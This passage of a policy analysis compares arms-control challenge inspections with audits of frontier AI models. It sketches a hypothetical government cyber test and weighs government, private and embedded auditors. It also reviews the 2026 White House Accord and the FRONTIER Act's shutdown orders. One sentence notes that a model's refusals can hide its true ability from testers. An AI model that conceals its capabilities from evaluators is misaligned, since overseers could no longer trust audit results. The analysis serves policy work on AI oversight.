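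Under the treaty, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but only to settle whether that state is breaking the treaty. A country that suspects another's pesticide factory of making nerve agent, for example, must identify the site and the concern in its request. The treaty organisation's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can then stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

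At the site, the inspectors and the host country negotiate what the inspectors may see, a process the treaty calls "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for the treaty's listed chemicals or substances they break down into. The inspectors would then learn whether the factory's samples contained nerve agent, but not the recipe for its new pesticide. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them.

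A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Inspectors, in turn, may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the concern, or keep irrelevant material they collected by mistake. Such a rule would have barred anyone from keeping the conversations of Saddam Hussein's guards that had nothing to do with weapons.

The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The host can comment on the draft report. Afterwards the Council considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs. American AI testing has no equivalent penalty for an official who demands an audit in bad faith.

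The precedent has a serious weakness, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The organisation has carried out thousands of routine inspections, but countries have only rehearsed the challenge procedure. AI is also harder to inspect in one respect, because a model's ability is a matter of degree, unlike the presence of a banned chemical in a sample, and the model's refusals can hide it.

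The host's duty to offer an alternative transfers better to AI audits. Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could bargain this way, using more data or computing power to make up for less access to the model. Their results suggest that extra queries can make up for less access when an auditor is measuring bias, but not when it is looking for manipulated answers.

### One test, from request to deletion

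No agency is known to follow the procedure below, which applies the treaty's approach to the water utility example. Days are working days, counted from when the testers first have a working connection to the model.

1. Ten days before the test, the testing centre sends the developer its question, the legal or contractual basis for asking it, and the reason this model qualifies. It asks for a version without refusals, with the cyber classifiers off and the biology filters on. It also publishes the fingerprint of its secret annex.
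2. The developer has three days to object to a reviewer outside the agency, who can strike out anything beyond the agreed purpose. If nobody objects, the test goes ahead.
3. The two sides negotiate access. The developer doesn't want to reveal log-probabilities, because they could give away the model's size, so it offers twice as many runs. The centre accepts, since it can see for itself whether the model breaks in.
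4. On day 1 the clock starts. The weights stay on the developer's servers, the simulated utility has no internet connection, and an inspector general receives a copy of every log.
5. On day 9 the model finds a real flaw in the software of a commercial pump controller. The centre tells the manufacturer and records that it did so. It doesn't tell anyone who runs cyber operations.
6. On day 20 the testers' accounts expire.
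7. On day 22 the developer and the reviewer receive the draft finding at the same moment. The developer has three days to correct factual errors in writing, and no official outside the centre may discuss the draft with it.
8. On day 27 the centre issues its finding, with reasons. If the model is over the threshold, the finding says what change would bring it back under. The reviewer decides any appeal within six days.
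9. The centre then deletes the outputs it no longer needs. The inspector general keeps the logs, and the developer keeps a sealed copy of the tested version for two years. The result goes into a yearly report to the legislature.

The test itself would fit within the 30 days of access that the June order allows. The ban on outside conversations is the least secure step, because an official can always call the developer from a private phone. The developer could also stall in step 3, and a voluntary scheme offers little remedy beyond recording the refusal in the finding.

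### Who should do the auditing?

A government body can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what foreign hackers can do. It also has more to bargain with than any other auditor, because it belongs to the government that buys models and controls exports. Its leverage would grow if its findings determined whether a model could be sold. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually authorise releases on the basis of independent tests, and that governments could deny advanced chips to developers that don't comply. Rules requiring auditors to give reasons and allow appeals would matter far more under such a system than under today's voluntary one.

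Brundage and colleagues favour an industry of for-profit and nonprofit private auditors because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility, or let companies audit themselves. They propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer.

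Private auditors also spread power out. If five firms each audit one developer, no single official controls all five findings. But the developer usually pays, and an auditor that gets half its income from one client will be reluctant to publish findings that client dislikes. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. This would bring back some of the risk of state coercion, because whoever can withdraw an auditor's accreditation can also pressure it.

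The third option is to place evaluators inside the company. In a September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them continuous access, at the same level as employees who do similar work, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons. It could redact sensitive facts from a report but not unfavourable ones, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, and to a government body only if other mechanisms had failed.

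An arrangement like this gives officials little to bargain with, because they see the worst findings late or not at all. The danger is that the developer, which controls the building, will capture the auditors. Embedded work has been useful so far, and METR's pilot at Anthropic found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. But Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face attack could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand, and couldn't query the main model involved.

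| Auditor | Risk of state coercion | Risk of capture by the developer | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | High, since the same government buys and restricts models | Moderate while access is voluntary | Hacking and weapons tests that need classified knowledge |
| Private auditors under public oversight | Moderate, through their licences | Moderate to high if the developer pays | Whether a company follows its own safety rules |
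| Embedded evaluators | Low, unless findings go straight to officials | High, since the developer controls the building | Models that a company uses internally |

A mixture seems better than any one of these, because a developer that has won over its embedded evaluators would still face a government test, and an official with a grudge would have to explain why a private auditor had found nothing wrong. It would be expensive and would need more auditors than now exist. Politicians disagree about the balance. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, cites a Washington Examiner report that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers third-party audits insufficient on their own. The newsletter itself argues that if only a few firms qualify as assessors, waiting for an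 appointment could keep a new company out of the market as effectively as a ban.

### The White House Accord

The Accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on private auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology evolves.

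The White House announced dates for some of this on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

The Accord gives officials little direct leverage because auditors report to company boards, not to an agency. It does much less to keep companies from capturing their auditors, since each company hires its own and none of the four layers requires it to publish the findings. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the approach corporate self-policing.

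It was uncertain whether companies would keep earlier promises of this kind. In November 2024, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to President Biden, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would make audits compulsory and restrict the government's power to shut a model down. It sorts developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations by size, and counts a developer as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. The developer couldn't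 make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so there would be no private draft to bargain over.

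The verifier doesn't approve releases. The bill itself requires the developer to say how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, but not to follow them. The department's rules could, however, require corrective action in some circumstances. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of verification, praises the bill but wants the government to have ways to close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

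Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill does not require them to be independent of the government, even though the department could revoke their licences, for instance if it considered their methods obsolete. The Attorney General could ask for a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, and no clause limits how prosecutors may use them.

#### Emergency orders

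The strongest protection against coercion is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and must describe the danger, the restriction and the conditions for lifting it. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it only on new findings. The Secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met, so officials couldn't legally keep it in place to get an unrelated concession after the developer had fixed the problem.

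Under these rules, the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would have needed a stated basis and a copy to Congress within three days. Anthropic might still have had to keep the model offline for just as long. The Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent, and has 30 days to decide after a developer asks for a hearing. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before the Secretary or a judge reached a decision.

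The bill makes section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could choose a different ground. A letter based only on Chinese access might fall outside the section, and a label such as "supply-chain risk" would fall outside it if the label were based on a contract dispute. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment.

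#### What each one contains

| Rule | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and purpose limitation | Says what auditors should check; no limit on using the results | Ties verification to catastrophic risk; no general limit on officials' use of reports |
| Testers separate from operational agencies | Uses private auditors; no rule for government testers | Uses private auditors and verifiers; no rule for government testers |
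| Published criteria | None yet; companies are to agree on standards | Public rulemaking; methods for emergency orders are optional |
| Time limits | Only for setting up the controls | For emergency orders; none on extra assessments the government can demand |
| Reasons and an appeal | None | Both, for emergency orders |
| Equal treatment | Same commitments for all six companies | Same duties within each size class; no rule that like results get like treatment |
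| Logs open to review | None | Verification reports and supporting records kept for at least five years |
| Deletion or return of test versions | None | None |
| Reports to a legislature | None | Copies of emergency orders, and regular reports |

Neither document governs the tests that CAISSI and the NSA already run. The FRONTIER Act would improve the rules for private audits and for shutdowns, but the terms for lending a test version to an intelligence agency would still depend on what the developer negotiated.

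#### Its prospects

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By early September it had only been referred to two committees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive supports it. The most disputed part of the wider package is its limits on state law. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this bill's limits target state safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill and a later administration enforced it weakly, those states would have less power to fill the gap, though their attorneys general could still sue under the federal law.

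Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The main committee will by then have a Democratic majority, and Keith expects Representative Frank Pallone to chair it (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026).
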